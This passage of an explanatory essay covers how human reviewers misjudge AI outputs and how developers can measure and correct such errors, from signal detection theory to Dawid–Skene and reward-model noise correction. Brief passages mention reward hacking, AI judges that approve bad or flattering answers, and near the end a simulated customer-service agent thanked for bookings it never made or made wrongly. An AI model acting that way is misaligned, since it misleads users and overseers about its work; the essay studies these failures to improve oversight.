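False alarms rose too, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made people stricter. Two later studies, one of professionals screening for cervical cancer and one of baggage screeners, found gains in d′ as well. In the second, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners looked through five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They found a larger share of threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. It is unclear how long such gains last. Chen and Howe say that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen items, but the carry-over in Wolfe's skin-lesion study lasted much longer.

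Chen and Howe tried to avoid the fading by adding targets throughout. They compared this method with double reading, in which two people search every image and a third settles disagreements. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. The new method had only one person first search each image and used the time saved for extra images that always contained a target. Adding about 71 of these for every 100 real images raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%.

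When people searched for letters, the odds were about 11 to 1 that the extra images had made them stricter, but only about 3 to 1 that d′ was higher than with double reading. They also took longer to decide that an image was clear, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. With more realistic simulated tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and d′ was about the same. Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial, but they compared the method only with double reading, so it could still be better than a single reviewer with no extra items.

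Extra items seem to help only with faults that resemble them. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 160 students searched for a rare T or a rare O among similar letters. When every extra item contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved the most, and detection of the other didn't improve. In a related eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes resembling the more common extra target. If the same holds for text, planting invented citations would help reviewers notice invented citations but not security holes.

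Feedback wasn't essential. In another experiment, 80% of the extra items contained one letter, and some students received no feedback on them. Across both groups, hits on the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Hits on the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Becker and colleagues think the extra items worked mainly by making a target seem more common. They also suggest sensitivity improved, but they couldn't calculate d′ because false alarms were so rare. A stricter criterion might explain part of the gain.

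### When feedback makes misses more common

If nearly all outputs are sound, telling reviewers about their mistakes also teaches them to expect sound outputs, as the fake-ID studies show. In their second experiment, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues had 83 students each compare 100 pairs of photographs. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs, and students received feedback after every answer, only after errors, or not at all.

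Students given either kind of feedback accepted more of the fakes when fakes were rare. Without feedback, rarity had no significant effect. In a third experiment with less similar photographs of the same person, rarity made students more lenient even without feedback, though it didn't significantly change their error rates. Each combination of conditions had only about nine students, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

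Experience didn't solve the problem. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three online studies, the largest with 1,462 people. Bar staff, guards, police officers and others who said they checked IDs at work showed the same pattern as everyone else. In one version, feedback asked people to look at each pair again and consider the similarities or differences. When fakes were rare, bar staff given this feedback did worse than people without such jobs, though the researchers want to see that result replicated. They also note that warnings, extra time and bursts of fakes had failed to prevent the shift in earlier face-matching studies. Bursts therefore can't be relied on for every kind of judgment.

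Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which misleading feedback changed people's criterion. In one, researchers told people that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses, and people then found more of the rare targets. In a simulated mammography task, exaggerated summaries of missed cancers made people too strict. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit from false feedback. False feedback might be acceptable in a short experiment, but it will teach paid raters the wrong standard, and they may stop trusting corrections if they discover the deception.

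### Feedback without a known answer

Giving reviewers accurate feedback requires someone to know the right answer, but developers often need human oversight because nobody knows it. If three specialists must judge whether a long legal answer is sound before the reviewer can get feedback, the developer could use their label and skip the reviewer.

Reviewers get some feedback from their work, but it can be one-sided. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues point out that an ID checker may never learn about an accepted fake, but a customer whose genuine card is rejected can protest and show another document. Someone who rejects a coding agent's harmless command will notice that work has stopped, but may never hear about a subtle fault in code they approved. Learning only from false rejections would make both the ID checker and the code reviewer more lenient.

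Planting faults avoids part of the problem, because a developer who changes a correct total from 408 to 398 knows that the new answer is wrong. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and planting them doesn't prove that the unaltered answers are sound. Suppose 10% of the "sound" items contain a fault that the developer missed. A neutral reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 will reject 83% of these faulty items and be wrongly corrected each time. The mislabeled items also lower the reviewer's calculated d′ to about 1.67.

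Automatic tests, later outcomes and expert agreement can show whether some answers are correct. Without any of these, a developer can still measure whether reviewers are consistent, but can't teach them to be accurate.

### A protocol for 1,000 outputs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chatbot answers, about 5% of them faulty, and five reviewers. Two reviewers judge each answer independently, so each reviewer judges 400. The developer could mix in checks, as in the translation study that Mathur and colleagues analysed. Each batch of 100 items in that study contained 70 machine translations, 10 deliberately damaged copies, 10 human translations and 10 repeated items. Reliable workers gave the repeated items similar scores and the damaged copies lower scores.

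Reviewers begin with a tutorial and a test. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection* describes a platform, Crowdaq, that limits workers' attempts at a test and randomly selects the questions each time. Reviewers receive feedback during training, and the threshold for rejection they form with it can persist, so about 17% of the training items should be faulty, the same share that reviewers will see later.

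Each reviewer then works for eight days, one session a day. A session contains 50 new answers, 10 known-faulty answers, 10 known-sound answers and, after the first day, 5 repeats from earlier days. Each reviewer sees the items in their own random order, with half of the known-faulty and known-sound answers in each half of the session. There is a ten-minute break between the halves. Reviewers use the four-step scale and can press "can't tell" if information is missing. They know how serious each kind of error is and how long the session will last, but receive no feedback on individual answers during the sessions.

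This requires 2,975 judgments, about three times as many as judging each answer once. At a minute per judgment, each reviewer works for about ten hours. When the two reviewers disagree, a third judges the answer. Chen and Howe report that Breast Screen Victoria does this with mammograms. If errors were independent, reviewers as lenient as A would disagree about 110 times, and neutral reviewers about 280 times. They may disagree less often in practice, because people tend to miss the same difficult faults.

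| Part of the protocol | What it does | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random orders | Prevents one preceding item from biasing every judgment of an answer | AI labelling (machine translations) and other text labelling |
| Known-answer items | Measure d′ and $c$, and make faults less rare | AI labelling for measuring reviewers; perception research for reducing misses |
| Repeated items | Show how often reviewers agree with themselves | AI labelling |
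| Four-step scale | Gives three cut-offs and an ROC curve | Mostly perception research, with one test on an AI system's ratings |
| Stated costs | Move the criterion | Perception research |
| "Can't tell" button | Separates missing information from a verdict | Surveys |
| Break halfway through | May limit a decline during the session | Perception research, with weak results |
| No feedback after training | Avoids teaching reviewers that faults are rare | Perception research, including face matching |
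| Third reviewer | Settles disagreements | Medical screening |

Each reviewer judges 80 known-faulty and 80 known-sound answers, enough to estimate d′ (how well they tell faulty answers from sound ones) to within about ±0.5 and $c$ (their bias towards approving or rejecting) to within about ±0.25. The estimates describe a queue in which 17% of the answers are faulty, and they apply to the new answers only if reviewers can't recognise the planted ones. If the known-faulty answers include 20 of each of four types of fault, the developer can also see which types reviewers tend to miss.

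Comparing the two halves of the sessions, with all reviewers combined, could detect a fatigue effect of about 0.4 in d′ or 0.2 in $c$, but not a smaller one. If reviewers give the same verdict again on 90% of the 175 repeated answers, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The protocol is much too small to estimate how strongly each reviewer's last answer affects the next one.

With a budget of only 1,500 judgments, the developer should drop the second judgment of each answer and keep the known-answer items. Two lenient reviewers can agree on almost everything while approving the same faults, and only the known-answer items would reveal this. Each reviewer would then judge 200 new answers, 50 answers known to be faulty and 50 known to be sound.

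## Estimating and removing reviewer error afterwards

Reviewers make some errors even under a careful protocol, and many developers have old labels that were collected without one. Developers can still estimate each reviewer's error rate if several reviewers judged the same outputs, or if someone can supply a few correct labels. They can then use those estimates to decide how much to trust each label.

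### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their model has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since. The correct labels and each reviewer's error rates are both unknown, but a developer who knew one could estimate the other. The method starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates.

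Suppose Reviewers A and B and a third reviewer, C, judge the same 5,000 outputs, of which 10% are faulty. A rejects 60% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, B rejects 95% and 40%, and C rejects 80% and 20%. The developer knows none of these figures and sees only how often each combination of verdicts occurs:

| A | B | C | Outputs | Chance of a fault, first round | Chance of a fault, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
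| Reject | Reject | Reject | 246 | 99% | 93% |
| Reject | Reject | Approve | 129 | 63% | 44% |
| Reject | Approve | Reject | 39 | 62% | 31% |
| Approve | Reject | Reject | 494 | 70% | 31% |
| Reject | Approve | Approve | 111 | 4% | 3% |
| Approve | Reject | Approve | 1,406 | 5% | 3% |
| Approve | Approve | Reject | 521 | 5% | 2% |
| Approve | Approve | Approve | 2,054 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The algorithm can start with a majority vote, which labels the 908 outputs in the first four rows faulty and the other 4,092 sound. If those labels were right, reviewer A would have rejected 414 of the faulty outputs (46%) and 111 of the sound ones (3%). B would have rejected 96% of the faulty outputs and 34% of the sound ones, and C would have rejected 86% and 13%.

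The next step, the E-step, uses these rates to calculate $q_i$, the chance that output $i$ is faulty. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_j L_{ij}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is $H_j/F_j$ if reviewer $j$ rejected the output and $(1-H_j)/(1-F_j)$ if reviewer $j$ approved it. For the 494 outputs that only A approved, the odds are $\frac{0.18}{0.82}\times\frac{0.54}{0.97}\times\frac{0.96}{0.34}\times\frac{0.86}{0.13}$, or about 2.3, which is a 70% chance of a fault.

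The M-step then counts the errors again, treating each output as partly faulty and partly sound. The 494 outputs now count as 346 faulty ones and 148 sound ones. With $r_{ij} = 1$ for a rejection and 0 for an approval,

$$H_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i r_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad F_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i) r_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i$$

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Because this table has no sampling error, the estimates settle at the true rates after many rounds. The last column shows the resulting chances. A majority vote would reject all 494 outputs that only A approved, although 342 of them are sound. B rejects so many sound outputs that its rejection is weak evidence that an output is unsound.

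A developer who rejects only outputs that are more likely faulty than sound would make 290 errors, compared with 510 for the majority vote, but 272 of the 290 would be false approvals. A developer who minds false approvals more than false rejections can reject at a lower probability of a fault. In this table, rejecting every output with more than a 30% chance of being faulty gives the same decisions as the majority vote.

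In a simulation with artificial annotators, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the correct labels than a majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately wrong, and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators mostly erred by missing positives, much as lenient reviewers miss faults.

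### What the algorithm needs

A developer needs at least three reviewers to estimate their error rates from their verdicts alone. Two reviewers produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so the developer has three independent numbers for five unknowns (the share of faulty items and two error rates per reviewer). Three reviewers produce seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites the same minimum of three informative labels per item from earlier work. The developer must also assume that reviewers do better than chance, because the estimates would fit the verdicts equally well if "faulty" and "sound" were swapped.

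Known-answer items can make up for a missing third reviewer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had labels from only two AI classifiers, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene model assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. A tiring reviewer breaks the first assumption, and a fault that every reviewer finds hard to spot breaks the second. The alternative GLAD model gives each item its own difficulty, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that it assumes symmetric errors. It therefore can't represent a lenient or strict reviewer. Sorting outputs into two classes can also be a mistake. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if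 quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene has a loss that doesn't shrink as more items arrive.

Sparse feedback is a bigger problem. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users' reactions to language models' answers in 20 exam subjects to estimate each model's accuracy by subject. In sessions of 50 questions, giving every subject the same overall average did better than the subject-by-subject methods, including versions of Dawid–Skene and GLAD, for 14 of 18 models, because two or three questions per subject left little to estimate from. When the researchers pooled the sessions and used simple counts, correcting the wrong feedback raised the score from 0.852 to 0.886, and also filling in the missing feedback raised it to a perfect 1.

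*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to comparisons between AI answers, with "tie" as a third verdict. It then weights each comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Agreement $s$ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and the weight is $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88. The weight never falls below one half, so even an evenly split comparison counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

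They report better results than standard methods, and describe the inferred preference as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. But reviewers whose taste differs from the majority's still get lower reliability scores, so a careful reviewer with unusual values can score as low as a careless one.

### The value of a second opinion

A misses 40% of faults, so when 5% of outputs are faulty, about 2.2% of A's approvals are faulty, as in the earlier queue of 2,000. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates must also approve each output. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both miss only $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the faults, and the faulty share of approved outputs drops to about 0.9%. The developer pays for twice as many judgments and keeps 90% of the sound outputs instead of 95%.

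Shared errors remove much of this gain. Suppose that one fault in five fools everybody, and that each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the others. Each still misses 40% overall, but two reviewers together now miss 25%:

| Approvals required | Faulty share, independent errors | Faulty share, some faults fool everyone | Sound outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17% | 2.17% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.92% | 1.44% | 90% |
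| 3 | 0.39% | 1.29% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 1.35% | 77% |

When reviewers make the same errors, five reviewers produce a slightly worse set than three, because the extra two catch almost no additional faults but reject more sound outputs.

Dawid–Skene would not detect faults that every reviewer misses, because the faulty outputs get the same judgments as sound ones. In this example, it would estimate the prevalence of faults at about 4% instead of 5% and each reviewer's hit rate at about 75% instead of 60%. Known-answer items can reveal these shared misses if reviewers judge the same items. Of 80 known-faulty answers, two reviewers should both miss about 13 if their errors are independent, compared with about 20 in this example. Chance could easily shift either figure by six, so a reliable test needs several hundred items.

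Using an AI judge as the second reviewer doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), AI judges agreed with two human annotators in 88% of comparisons, but the categories hardest for the judges were also hardest for the people. *BAITBENCH* (2026) checked two AI judges that agreed on 93.6% of all cases. In a sample of 23 cases where they agreed, mostly chosen for their difficulty, the judges matched the human label in only 18. Because of that selection, the result doesn't measure the judges' usual accuracy, but it shows that two judges can make the same mistake.

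A large number of poor AI labels may add little to a few human ones. *The RAT* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, now an old model, as a judge alongside 200 human-labelled samples. The judge approved so many bad results that even many of its labels couldn't replace a modest amount of human annotation.

### A criterion that moves

Dawid–Skene gives each reviewer one fixed pair of error rates. A hierarchical signal detection model gives each reviewer a d′ and lets the criterion change from item to item. For reviewer $j$ and item $t$, let $s_t$ be $+\tfrac12$ if the item is faulty and $-\tfrac12$ if it is sound. Then

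$$P(\text{reject}) = \Phi\big(d'_j s_t - c_{jt}\big), \qquad c_{jt} = m_j + x_{jt} - h_j r_{t-1}$$

$$x_{jt} = a_j x_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

The criterion $c_{jt}$ has three parts: the reviewer's long-run average $m_j$, the previous answer's effect $h_j r_{t-1}$ (as in the logistic history model), and a slow drift $x_{jt}$. On each item, the drift equals a share $a_j$ of its previous value plus a small random change $\varepsilon_{jt}$. If $a_j$ is close to 1, a period of strictness lasts a long time.

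The model is hierarchical because it treats the reviewers as members of one group and estimates the group's average and spread along with each person's values. This makes estimates based on little data more stable. Suppose the group's average criterion is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and one reviewer's measured criterion is 0.70. The model lowers that figure to about 0.47 if it comes from 20 faulty and 20 sound items, but only to about 0.63 if it comes from 100 of each.

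*A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind, with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$. In its simulations, assuming a fixed criterion made people seem to repeat their previous answer even when that answer had no effect on them, because a strict spell produces several rejections in a row. It also made their estimated d′ too low. For example, if the criterion varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true d′ of 1.90 is estimated as $1.90/\sqrt{1+0.5^2}$, or 1.70.

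A simpler correction takes the apparent effect of the previous answer on the current one and subtracts the apparent effect of the *next* answer, which can't have influenced the current one. According to Vloeberghs and colleagues, this works only if people respond to their earlier answers in certain ways. *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (2022) adds that drift alone makes the tendency to repeat an answer look stronger after mistakes than after correct answers, which a researcher could easily misread as a reaction to the mistake.

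The model recovered the path of the criterion well in a simulation of 50 people making 500 judgments each. The correlation between the true and estimated paths averaged about 0.84 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.96 across individuals. When the researchers fitted the model to real data from 20 people with 2,790 judgments each, $a$ was between 0.81 and 0.96, so a shift in the criterion would fade by half within about 3 to 17 items. That is much faster than the changes that fatigue would produce over a session.

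A developer could use the estimated path to interpret each label according to where the reviewer's criterion was at the time. In a queue with 5% faults, a rejection by a reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 has a 39% chance of being right when the criterion is at +0.70, but only an 11% chance when it is at −0.70. Nobody seems to have tried this on judgments of AI output. Fitting the model also requires items whose faults are already known, and the protocol for 1,000 outputs gives only 160 known answers for each of five reviewers, far fewer than Vloeberghs and colleagues used.

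### Error rates that differ from output to output

Reviewers' error rates also vary with the output, and in logs from real products each output usually has only one label. The label-noise formula then has too many unknowns to solve. If users approve 70% of answers of some kind, all of those answers may be sound, with users rejecting 30% of them by mistake. Or half may be sound, with users approving all the sound answers and 40% of the faulty ones. Both cases give a 70% approval rate, so collecting more of these labels can't show which is true.

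If reviewers' error rates are the same for every kind of output, the developer has only two to estimate, the rate of wrongly approving and the rate of wrongly rejecting, and can do so from outputs that are certainly sound or certainly faulty. If the rates vary, each additional kind of output adds two more. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that some error remains in this case unless the developer has clean samples or makes strong assumptions about the data. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) proposes attaching a confidence score to each label, which is another reason to ask reviewers for ratings.

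CleanRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses a small set of correct labels, equal to 5% of the training data in their experiments. A small network estimates the false-rejection rate $\mu(x)$ and the false-approval rate $\nu(x)$ for each output $x$. The method then converts each label $r$ (1 for an approval, 0 for a rejection) into a corrected value:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}$$

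If reviewers reject 5% of sound answers of a given kind and approve 40% of faulty ones, an approval becomes 1.09 and a rejection becomes −0.73. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they average to the correct score, which is $0.95 \times 1.09 - 0.05 \times 0.73 = 1$ for sound answers and $0.4 \times 1.09 - 0.6 \times 0.73 = 0$ for faulty ones.

CleanRM finds the rates by comparing the corrected values with the clean labels using optimal transport, which measures the least total effort needed to turn one collection of points into another. Moving a point takes more effort if the labels differ or if the outputs have different content. The network adjusts its estimates to minimize the total effort. If the method ignored content, it could match the overall share of approvals while pairing a medical answer with a cooking recipe.

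The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Let $\ell_1$ be the usual loss for an approval and $\ell_0$ the usual loss for a rejection. An approved output contributes

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

and a rejected one contributes the same expression with $\mu$ and $\nu$ swapped and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ swapped. With the rates above, an approval contributes $1.09\,\ell_1 - 0.09\,\ell_0$ and a rejection $1.73\,\ell_0 - 0.73\,\ell_1$. Rejections count for more because these reviewers seldom reject without cause. On average the result equals the loss on correct labels, provided that the estimated rates are right. If $\mu+\nu$ is close to 1, the division magnifies every small mistake in them.

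Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct labels that the reward model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all outputs | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
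| Best rival (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain came from letting the error rates vary. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error on every dataset. When the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, its score on the HarmBench safety test was 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 without correction.

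These tests simulated reviewer errors. The researchers treated the datasets' own ratings as correct and flipped some of them, at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. Real errors may follow patterns that are harder to learn. Clean labels are also hard to get in practice. For a log of 100,000 thumbs ratings, a clean set of 5% would require somebody to judge 5,000 answers correctly, although in one test the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set. If the experts who supply those labels also like flattery, CleanRM will treat that preference as correct.

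### Response times

A reviewer's response time is easy to record. In drift-diffusion models, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, so stronger evidence leads to faster decisions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this theory to link fast choices to strong preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should log response times, which standard preference datasets don't yet include.

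*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two options' scores in the faster ones. This avoids assuming an exact relationship between response time and strength of preference. Ranking within each annotator prevents the method from mistaking fast reading for strong preferences. With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data.

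Real response times were a poor signal in MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four annotations for each pair of answers, perhaps because the recorded times included rating and justifying each choice. Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed raised the score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference "clear" or "slight" raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

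Response time is even more ambiguous for approvals. A reviewer may approve an answer quickly because it is obviously fine or because they haven't read it. An approval can still be discarded if it came too quickly for the reviewer to have read the answer, such as three seconds for a 300-word answer.

### An AI judge of the annotator

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge how likely it is that a human choice reflects a cognitive bias. They add a "rationality" parameter $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of preferring one answer is $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$. Developers usually fix $\beta$ for everyone. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each choice:

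$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the judge's probability of bias, $\theta$ is a cut-off, and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around that cut-off. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with $D = 0.2$ has a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with $D = 0.8$ has a $\beta$ of 0.05, so it hardly affects training. The judge looks at the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps full weight.

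The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, the model trained with varying $\beta$ chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed $\beta$.

The judge makes errors too, and the method helped little when the judge's accuracy was low. For 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. When the researchers added random noise to the judge's scores, the adjustment still did more good than harm, but systematic errors are harder to handle. A judge with a systematic preference for flattery would give more weight to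 people who share it and less to people who don't. For some types of bias, the judge's scores may have pointed the wrong way, since the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger dataset to reverse the scores where necessary.

Horter and colleagues also simulated labels that favoured each answer equally often, and so contained no information about which was correct. The trained model was still right 82.7% of the time, so that knowledge must have come from the judge. A developer with such a judge could ask it for the answer directly, and the method then replaces human feedback more than it repairs it. The researchers acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people said they wanted risks paternalism, but reply that they intervene only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence works much better for questions with a right answer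 than for questions of taste.

### Learning only from clear reactions

A developer can discard doubtful labels instead of correcting them. *Learning through Discernment* studied a small AI model that worked in a simulated online shop by day and trained each night on its successful attempts. A second model, which did not change, judged which attempts had succeeded from the simulated users' reactions. It gave no verdict when its confidence was below a threshold. The researcher chose the lowest threshold that kept false approvals to at most 3% of negative reactions.

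At that threshold, the reader classified only 30% of the reactions in a test set. For 92% of those, its classification matched that of the larger model that had trained it, and it misread 2.9% of negative reactions as approval. The limit didn't always hold for unfamiliar tasks. The researcher rebuilt the reader nine times, each time leaving out one type of task and then testing the reader on that type. The false-approval rate was under 3% for four types, with a low of 0.5%, and just under 4% for three, but it reached 6.9% for writing and 8.1% for booking and ordering.

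Even if the reader accepts only 3% of bad attempts, many of the lessons can be wrong when most attempts fail. A later version recognised 44% of genuine approvals at the same limit. If half of 1,000 reactions are approvals, it accepts 220 good attempts and 15 bad ones, so about 6% of the lessons are wrong. If only 100 are approvals, it accepts 44 good attempts and 27 bad ones, so 38% are wrong.

In the shop, the first 30% reader mistook polite farewells, such as warm thanks from a customer who was giving up, for approval. Three of five simulated runs collapsed after learning from one to three of these misread farewells on the first night. The later version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict, which cut such mistakes from 15.8% to 1.0%. But it left the shop assistant with about 2 lessons a day, compared with about 20 when lessons were based on true outcomes. For two weeks,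 four of its five runs did nearly as well as training on true outcomes, scoring 53 to 60 out of 100. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were wrong. The researcher couldn't explain the decline, and the shortage of lessons is only one possible cause.

The method failed completely where users couldn't see the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see the booking records, so they sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had never made or had made wrongly. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the examples the agent learned from were failures. A higher confidence threshold wouldn't have helped, since the reader was 99% confident in one of these cases.
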